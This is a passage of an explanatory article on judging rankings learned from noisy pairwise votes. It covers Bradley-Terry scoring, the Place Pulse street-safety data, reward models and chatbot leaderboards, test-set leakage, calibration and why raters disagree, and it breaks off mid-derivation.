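# Evaluating rankings learned from noisy pairwise human votes

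## How does a ranking come out of pairwise votes?

A pairwise vote is one person's choice of the better of two things, such as two photographs, two essays or two chatbot answers. Given enough votes, a statistical model can estimate a score for every item, and sorting the items by score gives the induced ranking. Psychologists have measured tastes this way since the 1920s. Public leaderboards now rank chatbots with the same method, and developers use it to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can select the better ones or train the model to produce them. The votes are noisy because people often disagree about the same pair. A ranking can therefore look exact and still be wrong, and judging it takes some knowledge of where the scores come from and how they will be used.

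Place Pulse 2.0 is a convenient case to follow from start to finish. The project, described in *Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016), showed website visitors random pairs of images drawn from 110,988 Google Street View images of 56 cities in 28 countries. Visitors chose one of six questions, such as "Which place looks safer?" or "Which place looks more boring?", and answered by clicking on one of the two images. Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 volunteers cast 1,169,078 votes, of which 370,134 were about safety.

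The researchers wanted a safety score for any street in any city. They could then study how a street's appearance relates to its residents' health and behavior, and a city government could use the scores when deciding where to spend money. New York alone has roughly a million street blocks, too many for volunteers to vote on, so the researchers also needed scores for images that had received no votes.

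### Why people compare and do not grade

The website could have asked for a grade from 1 to 10, but one person's 7 is another person's 5, and a person's own standard may drift over an afternoon. Grades seem to hold more information, since a comparison can be worked out from two grades but not the reverse. This is a reason to prefer grades only if people grade as accurately as they compare.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 workers, some of whom gave numbers while the others compared items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The error rate was 6% against 17% when people judged how much of a box a circle filled, and 40% against 42% when they looked for spelling mistakes.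 In the remaining task, which was about advertising tag-lines, comparing produced slightly more errors (44% against 42%). That task had no right answer, so an "error" there meant that workers contradicted one another. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and usually took a little over half the time.

That exception matters a little, because most rankings of the kind discussed here concern taste. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on taste. The same experts graded and compared 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from grades. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 grades, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Some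 of this advantage may still come from the coarse grading scale, since 50 paintings graded from 1 to 5 have to share grades.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that scores learned from comparisons have arbitrary units. The scores can rank one painting above another without showing whether either is good. To show that, the researchers anchored the scale using paintings on which the experts' grades agreed.

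### From votes to scores

The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a score $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If three street images, A, B and C, have safety scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, then A beats B with probability 0.62, B beats C with probability 0.62, and A beats C with probability 0.73. Each half-point gap gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, and multiplying the odds for the two gaps gives 2.72 to 1 for A against C. So the results of A against B and of B against C imply a result for A against C, even if nobody compared those two.

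In practice the votes are known and the scores are not. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded votes were most probable, which amounts to maximizing the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{\text{votes}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})}}$$

Suppose each pair gets 100 votes, and A beats B 62 times, B beats C 62 times and A beats C 73 times. If all three scores are zero, every vote had a probability of one half, and the log-likelihood is −207.9. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 raise it to −191.1, and the best scores are about 0.99, 0.49 and 0. Upsets keep the scores from drifting apart because they lower the log-likelihood more than expected wins do. At scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a vote for A over C lowers it by 0.31, and a vote for C over A lowers it by 1.31. If an image has won every vote, the log-likelihood keeps rising as its score increases,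 so the score has no upper limit. This is very common with three or four votes per image, so practical versions also pull scores toward the middle.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, the operators set one older model at exactly 1,114 and score the rest relative to it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*).

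Numbers of that size come from the Elo system in chess, which uses the same curve on a stretched scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A's one-point lead over C would be 174 Elo points. Classic Elo also updates ratings after each contest instead of fitting all the contests at once. The new rating is the old one plus a constant times (the actual result minus the expected result), as given in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players in online games, keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each item. In the version Dubey and colleagues used, every image starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. A surprising result moves the estimate much more than an expected one, and the uncertainty shrinks with every vote. TrueSkill uses a bell curve instead of the Bradley-Terry curve, which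 makes little difference to the order.

The formula doesn't cover ties, so they have to be handled separately. Dubey and colleagues left them out, which removed 13.2% of the votes. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win for each item and a clear verdict as two wins for the winner, so a tie draws the two scores together. A third option is to give ties a probability. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes Davidson's version, in which the chance of a tie is a constant times the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With the constant at 0.5, two equal images tie 20% of the time, and A and C tie 18% of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an older alternative by Rao and Kupper, in which the judge cannot tell two items apart if their difference falls below a threshold.

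Under both versions, ties are more likely between items with close scores. For chatbots, this seems to be mostly false. Ties make up 30–40% of the votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues examined, and in the largest, the gap between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to whether a vote was a tie. Question difficulty did matter, with ties 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions. Ratings that ignored ties predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5–3% in relative terms. The street images in Place Pulse don't come with questions of varying difficulty, so the finding may not apply there.

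### What the model takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model assumes one scale that all raters share. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies this assumption to raters judging chatbot answers. In its account, every answer has one true value, each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the votes look random because chance decides which rater votes. The same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison itself. A fitted win probability of 62% may therefore mean that raters split 62 to 38 or that each rater wavers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

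For street images, Dubey and colleagues relied on an earlier, smaller Place Pulse study, which had found that age, gender and location did not drive people's choices. They collected no demographic data, so they could not test this with their own votes. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, later surveyed 1,000 people in five countries and did find differences. Groups within a country differed more often on safety than on any of the other nine qualities in the survey. However, there were no differences between demographic groups in Santiago or Singapore, and some of the differences found elsewhere rest on as few as four comparisons per image. These results cast doubt on using a single safety scale, but they hardly justify replacing it with several.

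The model also assumes a transitive order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Real votes can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, and then no set of scores fits them.

The third assumption is that votes are independent, which is why the log-likelihood is a sum over votes. In Place Pulse 2.0, 6,118 people voted once, 30 people voted more than 1,000 times, and one person voted 7,168 times. Under this assumption, that last person's votes count as 7,168 independent pieces of evidence, even though they all reflect the same person's habits.

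### Scores for a list, or a function for anything

So far each item has had its own score, as on a leaderboard. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, computes all its leaderboards with one open-source package that fits Bradley-Terry scores. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons there among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In theory, the number of votes needed to score *N* items separately grows at least as fast as *N* log *N*, and a leaderboard easily collects enough. However, because each score applies only to a model already on the list, a new model has no score until people vote on it.

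A reward model uses the same formula, but replaces the separate number for each answer with a function, nowadays a neural network, that takes in the text of an answer and outputs a score. Training adjusts the function until the winners of past votes tend to score higher than the losers. Sun and colleagues note that each answer typically appears in one comparison, so there are half as many votes as answers, far too few to score each answer separately. The function can still be trained because a vote on one answer also affects the scores of answers with similar content. It can also score answers that nobody has voted on, which is the reason for building it.

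Errors in an item's fitted score come mainly from too few votes or odd ones, and more votes on that item will help. A learned function may misjudge an answer unlike any in its training data, even if it was trained on plenty of votes. Testing against held-back votes on familiar items is a fair check of a leaderboard, but a learned function also needs a test on unfamiliar items.

Dubey and colleagues had to choose between these approaches for Place Pulse 2.0. Earlier work on subjective qualities of images used TrueSkill to turn the votes into a score per image, then trained a model to predict the score from the picture. But TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image for a stable score, they write, which for their collection meant 1.2 to 1.9 million votes per question. After 33 months they had an average of 3.35 comparisons per image per question. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict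 Urban Safety Perception* (2025), which uses the same data, puts the threshold at about 22 comparisons and keeps only the images that reach it. Another weakness of the two-step approach is that the first step ignores the pictures, so two nearly identical streets get unrelated scores if their few votes happened to differ.

The researchers trained networks on the pairs directly. Their simpler network takes in both images and predicts which one wins. It doesn't score images individually, so its predictions can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Their fuller network also scores each image separately, and training penalizes it whenever the loser of a vote scores higher than the winner. On safety votes held out from training, the simpler network predicted the voter's choice 65.3% of the time and the fuller one 73.5%.

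Finally, the researchers had the simpler network judge random pairs until every image had 30 artificial votes, and computed TrueSkill scores from those votes. These scores predicted the human votes correctly 67.8% of the time, more often than the network's own judgments did, presumably because averaging over 30 votes smooths out its mistakes. The researchers did not test TrueSkill on the human votes as a competing method, so their case against the two-step approach rests on arithmetic about vote counts rather than a direct comparison.

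*UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. It starts from TrueSkill scores and fits them to features such as façade quality and street cleanliness, which a vision-language model grades from the picture. Its accuracy of 72.2% is an average over all six questions, with "equal" allowed as a third answer, so it is not comparable with the 73.5%.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

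Most of the tests in later sections compare one ranking with another, and two measures do nearly all of that work. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of items. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact opposites. Spearman's rho looks at positions instead. It is the correlation between an item's place in one ranking and its place in the other. For *n* items without ties, with *d* the number of places an item has moved, it equals

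$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose the right order of five streets is A, B, C, D, E, and two models each get it slightly wrong.

| Model's order | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's tau | Sum of *d*² | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | A–B, D–E | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A, D, E | A–B, A–C | 0.6 | 6 | 0.7 |

Five streets make ten pairs. Each model orders eight correctly and two incorrectly, so tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both. Rho is lower for the second model because it places street A two ranks too low. Rho squares the rank errors, so one error of two places lowers it more than two errors of one place. Because tau and rho are on different scales, a rho of 0.7 from one study may reflect no better a ranking than a tau of 0.6 from another.

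### Four things to test

Researchers most often test a ranking by how well it predicts votes they held back. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those votes in which the higher-scoring item won, and the 73.5% above is an example. Place Pulse images form about six billion possible pairs, so random sampling almost never draws the same pair twice, and the label on a test pair is normally one person's vote.

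Someone mapping the safest and least safe streets cares about their order. Checking that order requires a trusted one to compare it with, which Place Pulse does not have. Some of the Mechanical Turk tasks in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* had one. In one of these tasks, workers judged the distances between American cities, and the researchers combined the answers of five workers at a time. The order from comparisons had a Kendall's tau of 0.547 with the true order, compared with 0.085 for the order from numerical estimates.

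A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) ranked four image generators using more than two million votes, gathered through the authors' employer's annotation service. On the question of which image people preferred, the top model scored 29.86 and the bottom one 21.99. A model's chance of beating another is its own score divided by the sum of the two scores, so the best of the four beats the worst in about 58 votes out of 100.

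The order of the scores can also be accurate when the gaps between them are not. In the spelling task, comparisons recovered the order better than numbers did (a tau of 0.277 against 0.129), but the scores were no closer to the truth. How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A reward model that only picks the best of several answers can have badly distorted gaps without doing harm, as long as the order is right, as Sun and colleagues argue at length. The gaps in the fuller Place Pulse network's scores are only loosely constrained, because the penalty is zero whenever the winner scores higher, regardless of the margin.

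The last test of a ranking is whether it works in use. A reward model succeeds if the language model trained on it gives better answers, and a safety map succeeds if it is accurate in a city where nobody voted. Dubey and colleagues scored 22,282 images from six such cities, including Durban and Seoul. Because they had no votes there to check against, they looked at the maps and judged that the scores matched visual intuition.

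## What does accuracy on held-out votes measure?

The fuller Place Pulse network agreed with 73.5% of the safety votes that Dubey and colleagues kept out of its training. Each of those votes was one person's click, and another visitor might have clicked on the other image. Some of the network's disagreements are therefore correct judgments, because the voter was in the minority, and some of its agreements are mistakes for the same reason. So its disagreement with about a quarter of the votes doesn't mean that it misjudges about a quarter of all pairs.

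### Three kinds of right answer

Researchers can measure pairwise accuracy against a single vote or against the majority vote of a panel of people who all judged the same pair. Ideally they would measure it against the true order, but that is usually unknown. For a question of taste, the true order can only mean something like the choice most people would make if everyone voted. Guessing scores 50% against any of these labels.

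Suppose a test consists of pairs of streets where 70% of people think one street looks safer than the other, and a model always picks that street. The model makes no mistakes, but it scores 70% if the labels are single random votes, 84% if they are majority votes of five random people, and 100% if they are the true order.

Larger panels get closer to the true order only if their members don't share a misunderstanding. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which pays crowd workers to label the web pages that are useful for a search. If the workers don't realize that someone is looking for one particular site, they will all label the wrong pages as useful, and hiring more workers won't help. Bing therefore also collected about 2.5 million pairs of results labeled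 by the people who had made the searches. Measured against these labels, the language model GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate. GPT-4 had an advantage because its prompt was chosen to match such labels. Still, a test that relied on the crowd workers would have counted GPT-4's correct answers as errors wherever the workers were wrong.

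Few pairs in Place Pulse have more than one vote, so a single vote usually has to serve as the label. Zhang and colleagues, whose UrbanAlign method uses the same votes, counted 360,095 different pairs for the safety question and found two or more votes for only 1,412 (0.4%). They tested on pairs from this small group, with the majority vote as the label, and reached 81.6% on safety. This isn't clearly an improvement on 73.5%, because both the labels and the pairs differ. They also say they required a strict majority, which would exclude every pair with two voters who disagreed, and such pairs are probably harder than average. However, the average agreement they report, 87.6%, looks low for that rule, because two voters who form a strict majority agree completely. Some evenly split pairs may therefore have stayed in.

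### How noisy votes lower accuracy

Suppose each vote has a probability *e* of going against the true order, and *e* is the same for every pair. Let *a* be the model's accuracy against the true order. The model agrees with a vote if both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. The observed accuracy *A* is the sum:

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

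If the model is right about 90% of pairs and 25% of votes are wrong, its observed accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. If the majority of five votes were used as the label, only about 10% of labels would be wrong, and the same model would score 82%.

Solving the formula for *a* gives a way to correct for the noise:

$$a = \frac{A - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Here (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 gives back 0.90. The result depends heavily on *e*, though. An estimate of 22% instead of 25% would put the model's accuracy at 86%, and an estimate of 30% would put it at 100%. To estimate *e*, researchers need repeated votes on the same pairs. Two independent votes agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which is 62.5% when *e* is 25%. The 1,412 safety pairs with repeated votes might be enough for a rough average of *e*, but they can't show which of the other 358,683 pairs are contested.

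That is a problem because *e* varies between pairs. People disagree most about close pairs, and models make most of their mistakes on them too. In the following example, half of the pairs have a wide gap in quality and half have a narrow one.

| Test pairs | Model is right | Votes go the wrong way | Model agrees with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Narrow gap | 80% | 45% | 53% |
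| All | 90% | 25% | 74% |

The model's accuracy and the average noise are the same as before, but the observed accuracy is now 74% instead of 70%. The correction turns this into 98%, which is far too high. The reason is easier to see in a version of the formula that holds in every case, where *b* is the share of pairs on which the model and the vote are both wrong:

$$A = a - e + 2b$$

If the model's mistakes were independent of the voters', *b* would be 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. In the table it is 0.045, because the model's mistakes are all on the pairs with the noisiest votes. In an extreme case, voters are always right about wide gaps and vote at random on narrow ones. A model that is right about the wide gaps then scores 75% however it ranks the narrow ones, and the correction always raises this to 100%.

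Shared mistakes have the same effect. A model trained on the votes of Bing's crowd workers could learn to favor the pages that the workers wrongly favor, which would increase *b* even on pairs with a wide gap. Repeated votes wouldn't reveal this, since the workers agree with one another.

A corrected accuracy is therefore a rough guess at best. Reporting accuracy separately for clear and contested pairs is safer. *TASTE* (2026) recommends this for its own dataset, in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs.

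### Which pairs are in the test

Accuracy on held-out votes can change a lot with the mix of close and widely separated pairs, even if the scoring model stays the same. If votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, a scoring model that orders every pair correctly agrees with 62% of votes on pairs half a point apart and 88% on pairs two points apart.

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy at different gaps between expert grades. Experts graded 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and then a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-14B, picked the better of two pieces. It agreed with the experts in 55.1% of comparisons when their grades were one point apart, 63.5% at two points and 64.4% at three. Accuracy fell to 56.2% at four points, but only 53 pairs were that far apart, so the fall may well be chance. Even the rise from one point to two is only borderline significant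 if each pair counts once. The model was also a weak judge of this material, since the grades it gave to pieces one at a time were almost unrelated to the experts' grades. A good scoring model should benefit more from a wide gap.

Dubey and colleagues found a larger contrast when they fed the features from their simpler network into RankSVM, a standard ranking method, and tested it on two sets of safety votes. It scored 72.4% on Place Pulse 2.0 and 81.6% on the older Place Pulse 1.0 (the match with UrbanAlign's figure is a coincidence). Place Pulse 1.0 has 4,109 images from four cities, and its pairs may be easier. But each image also appears in about 36 comparisons, so a model has many more chances to learn about the test images during training.

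Filtering votes can make a test easier in some ways and harder in others. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models predict which of two AI-built websites a user will prefer. They removed ties and pairs with nearly identical output, which makes the test easier. They also removed websites that failed to build, which makes it harder, because votes are easy to predict when one website is broken. Their best reward model agreed with about 70% of the 6,858 remaining votes. Its accuracy on the unfiltered votes would differ, but it is hard to say in which direction.

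### What the model has already seen

A model can also score well because the test repeats material from its training, a problem known as leakage. Kirin (2026) corrects a case of this in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. The first version of the paper reported that a small classifier could tell which of two replies a person had preferred from a language model's internal activity, with 84.5% accuracy. But Kirin had made several rows of data from each pair of replies and split the rows at random, so many test rows came from the same pairs as training rows. When Kirin kept each pair on one side of the split and made some smaller corrections, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

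*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this lesson a rule, splitting linked rows by the unit they share, such as a prompt, contest or research paper, and never by row. It assigns each unit to training or test with a hash, a fixed calculation on the unit's name, so old units stay where they were when the dataset grows. A fresh random shuffle would move some of them from training to test.

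The right unit depends on how people will use the ranking.

| What the split keeps together | What can still be on both sides | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each vote goes to a random side) | Pairs, items and raters | Prediction of further votes on familiar pairs |
| All votes on a pair | Items and raters | Prediction of new pairings of familiar items |
| All votes on an item | Raters | Prediction of votes on unfamiliar items |
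| All votes by a rater | Pairs and items | Prediction of votes by new people |

For a leaderboard with a fixed list of chatbots, a random split by vote is reasonable, since future votes will be about the same chatbots. Dubey and colleagues also split their votes at random, with 65% for training, 5% for tuning and 30% for testing. Pairs almost never repeat in Place Pulse 2.0, so almost every test pair was new to the network, but images do repeat. If a test image has six other safety votes, the probability that none of those votes is in the training set is 0.35⁶, or about 0.2%. The 73.5% is therefore mostly accuracy on images that the network had already seen, while the purpose of the project was to score streets that had no votes.

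Splitting by image discards many votes, because each vote involves two images. If researchers set aside 20% of the images for testing, both images are in the test set in only 4% of random pairs. Another 32% of pairs have one image in each set and must be discarded. Place Pulse could have used such a split, since 4% of its safety votes is still almost 15,000. But the test images would come from the same 56 cities as the training images, so testing a claim about new cities would require holding out whole cities.

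Votes from the same rater can also end up in both training and testing. This almost certainly happened with the person who voted 7,168 times, so the network could gain accuracy by learning that person's habits. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tests familiar and new raters separately, using five people's ratings of paintings. In one test, the model learns from a single rater and predicts the same rater's opinion of other paintings. Only the other test checks whether the model works for a new person, because the model learns from the average of four raters and predicts the fifth rater's opinion of paintings left out of training.

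Chi and colleagues split the votes by time. They trained their reward model on 20,160 older votes and tested it on newer ones, which often concerned websites built by more advanced models. This resembles real use, where a reward model has to score answers that did not exist when it was trained.

Suspiciously high accuracy is often the first sign of leakage. *TASTE* warns that anything above 78% on its data probably comes from leakage or faulty labels, because the designers disagree too often for a model to do better. In one dataset from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a classifier separated two groups of captions with a score of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. The groups went through different processing pipelines, and the score dropped to 0.730 once the researchers gave both the same formatting.

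A model that takes both items together can also get a misleading accuracy by learning to favor whichever comes first. Kirin trained such a model with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first, which gave an accuracy of 94.9%. With the preferred reply always second, the same model scores 19.2%, and averaging its judgments over both orders gives 64.7%. A model that scores each item separately cannot have this bias. For models that take both items together, the remedy is to run every pair in both orders, as Chi and colleagues did with their language-model judges.

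### Ties and margins of error

How ties are scored can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. If 13.2% of safety votes were ties, as in Place Pulse 2.0 overall, the network's 73.5% accuracy on decided votes would become 70.4% with half a point for each tie, or 63.8% with every tie counted as an error. UrbanAlign allows "equal" as an answer, and its accuracy on safety is 81.6% without the pairs that people called equal and 76.9% with them.

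Models can also produce ties. An earlier version of Kirin's paper cut off the ends of long conversations, which left the two replies identical in 7.7% of pairs. It counted these ties as errors, and the reported accuracy was four to five points too low. The current version gives half a point for an exact tie, which is what guessing would earn on average.

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent votes is

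$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

UrbanAlign has between 83 and 260 test pairs per question after ties are removed, and it leads weaker methods by five to ten points, so its lead on a single question can be partly luck. Small test sets also make tuning risky. Zhang and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings, and the best of so many would look good on a few hundred pairs by chance alone. They say they chose the settings on a separate validation set, which is the correct method.

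Dubey and colleagues had about 111,000 safety votes for testing, for which the formula gives a margin of 0.3 points. This margin is too small, because the votes are not independent. If each rater casts *m* votes and the results for two votes by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose 100 raters cast 100 test votes each, and the model predicts some raters better than others, so that *ρ* is 0.05. The variance then grows by a factor of 5.95, and at an accuracy of 73.5%, the margin grows from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

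The bootstrap, a more flexible method, draws many random samples from the test data, with replacement, and calculates the accuracy on each to see how much it varies. Linked votes have to stay together here too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions rather than single answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. Votes that share both raters and images are harder to handle, because no grouping separates them cleanly. A cautious researcher can run the bootstrap once by rater and once by image, and report the wider interval.

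Comparing two models on the same pairs is easier, because the hard pairs and odd votes are the same for both. Two of Kirin's networks scored 64.9% and 65.6%, each with a margin of about one point, so about two thirds of each interval overlaps with the other. Bootstrapping the per-pair differences gives a gap of 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4. This interval is tighter than the separate ones suggest, but it is still not convincing evidence of a difference.

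### Testing the probabilities

Accuracy does not depend on how confident a model is. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry score by ten would leave the order and the accuracy unchanged, but a predicted win probability of 62% would become 99%. Two common measures, log loss and the Brier score, do change with confidence. Both use *p*, the probability the model gave to the item that won the vote. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, which is the negative of the log-likelihood used to fit the scores, divided by the number of votes. The Brier score is the average of (1 − *p*)². Lower is better for both, and a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25.

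Take a pair on which 70 of 100 people vote for A, and three models that all favor A.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.685 | 0.246 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.389 | 0.294 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the overconfident model does worse than a coin flip on both log loss and the Brier score. The best prediction under both measures is 70%, the share of voters who prefer A, so a model scores better by predicting how people will split. This holds even when each test pair has a single vote, provided there are many pairs. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does, so a few careless clicks on obvious pairs can affect it a lot.

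Calibration isolates one part of this. A model is calibrated if, among all the votes where it gives an item a 70% chance, that item wins 70% of the time. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert f_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin *b*, $c_b$ is their average probability and $f_b$ is the share that came true. If a model gives half of its favorites a 90% chance of winning and the rest a 60% chance, and the two groups win 70% and 60% of their votes, the error is 0.10. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that assigns 50% to every pair can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

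Good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items whose six possible orders are equally likely. A model assigns a probability of one third each to the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but its probabilities for all six orders are wrong.

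The same researchers measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most tasks ask for the one correct answer out of four. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities and excluded the category of tasks with several correct answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting answers that don't address the question, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in those last two kinds of task can make an otherwise good answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. RewardBench 2 has correct answers, whereas Place Pulse has votes, so the RewardBench 2 results concern how often a reward model's highest-scoring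 answer is correct. A model could do well on this measure and still badly misjudge how many people would prefer one answer to another.

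## Why do raters disagree about some pairs?

Suppose 100 people compare street A with street B, and 62 of them say that A looks safer. The other 38 votes could have several causes. The streets may look almost equally safe, so small details decide each vote, and some of the 38 people might have chosen A on another day. Some may always find B safer because busy streets, which worry most people, reassure them. And some may have taken "safer" to mean less traffic while the others were thinking of crime. Collecting more votes will average out the random variation, but it won't make people with different tastes agree or fix an ambiguous question, which needs rewriting.

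Raters often change their own minds about a pair. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of those who changed their judgment may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and with 75 comparisons the margin of error is at least ten points. Excluding a few careless raters probably wouldn't help much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgments varied within a theme, and found a continuous spread with no separate group of bad raters.

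Stable differences in taste are also common, and psychologists measure them by having people rate the same things twice. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a person's two ratings of how dominant a face looks had a correlation of 0.62, while the ratings of two different people had a correlation of 0.37. For gender the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so people agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) attributed 75% of preferences in abstract art to private taste, against 40% for faces. Such percentages depend on the items. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites an earlier estimate that people share about half of their stable taste in faces, though the share differs greatly depending on how varied the faces are.

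*DesignPref* (Peng, 2025) reports similar evidence from about 12,000 pairwise comparisons of interface designs by 20 professional designers. Models of individual designers predicted those designers' votes better than a pooled model did, even with a twentieth of the examples. No model can predict random wavering, so the designers must have had stable habits of some kind.

Disagreements that arise because raters read the task differently are harder to count. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to each, often more than one. An ambiguous request was a cause in 20% and 22% of the sampled pairs, respectively. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to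 pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. Length was a cause in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%.

They conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they had no repeat votes to test it. Length is an obvious explanation for a split vote between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, but the split doesn't show that the same people would always prefer the longer answer.

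### Why one vote per pair is not enough

Votes from many people show how raters split on a pair, but not why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for anonymous votes in which people must choose a side. Even with unlimited votes, we can learn only the share of votes for each item in a pair.

Here are four populations in which A gets 62% of the votes.

| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with himself or herself |
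|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 62% of the time | 47% | 47% |
| 62% always pick A, 38% always pick B | 47% | 0% |
| 60% pick A nine times in ten, 40% pick A two times in ten | 47% | 24% |
| 24% always pick A, 76% see no difference and pick at random | 47% | 38% |

The first two columns would look the same in any dataset with one vote per person. The last row is an extreme case, because 76% is the largest share that could produce this result for people with no preference. Place Pulse avoids part of the problem by letting visitors call two streets equal, but a visitor who is nearly indifferent may still choose one.

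The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish disagreement over nearly equal items from disagreement caused by a vague question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a version of the model in which some questions produce noisier votes than others. An item's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores divided by the amount of noise. A half-point gap on a clear question gives the higher-scoring item a 62% chance of winning, and so does a two-point gap on a question with four times the noise.

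### What repeat votes add

The last column of the table requires repeated votes by the same person on the same pair. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two kinds of disagreement measures exactly how much raters' stable tendencies differ.

For one pair, let *p* be the probability that a particular rater picks A on any given occasion, and let $\overline{p}$ be its average over all raters. Two different raters disagree if the first picks A and the second picks B, or the other way round:

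$$D_{\text{different}} = 2\,\overline{p}\,(1 - \overline{p})$$

A single rater who votes twice disagrees with himself or herself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this over raters gives

$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(\overline{p} - \overline{p^2}\right)$$

where $\overline{p^2}$ is the average of the squares. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

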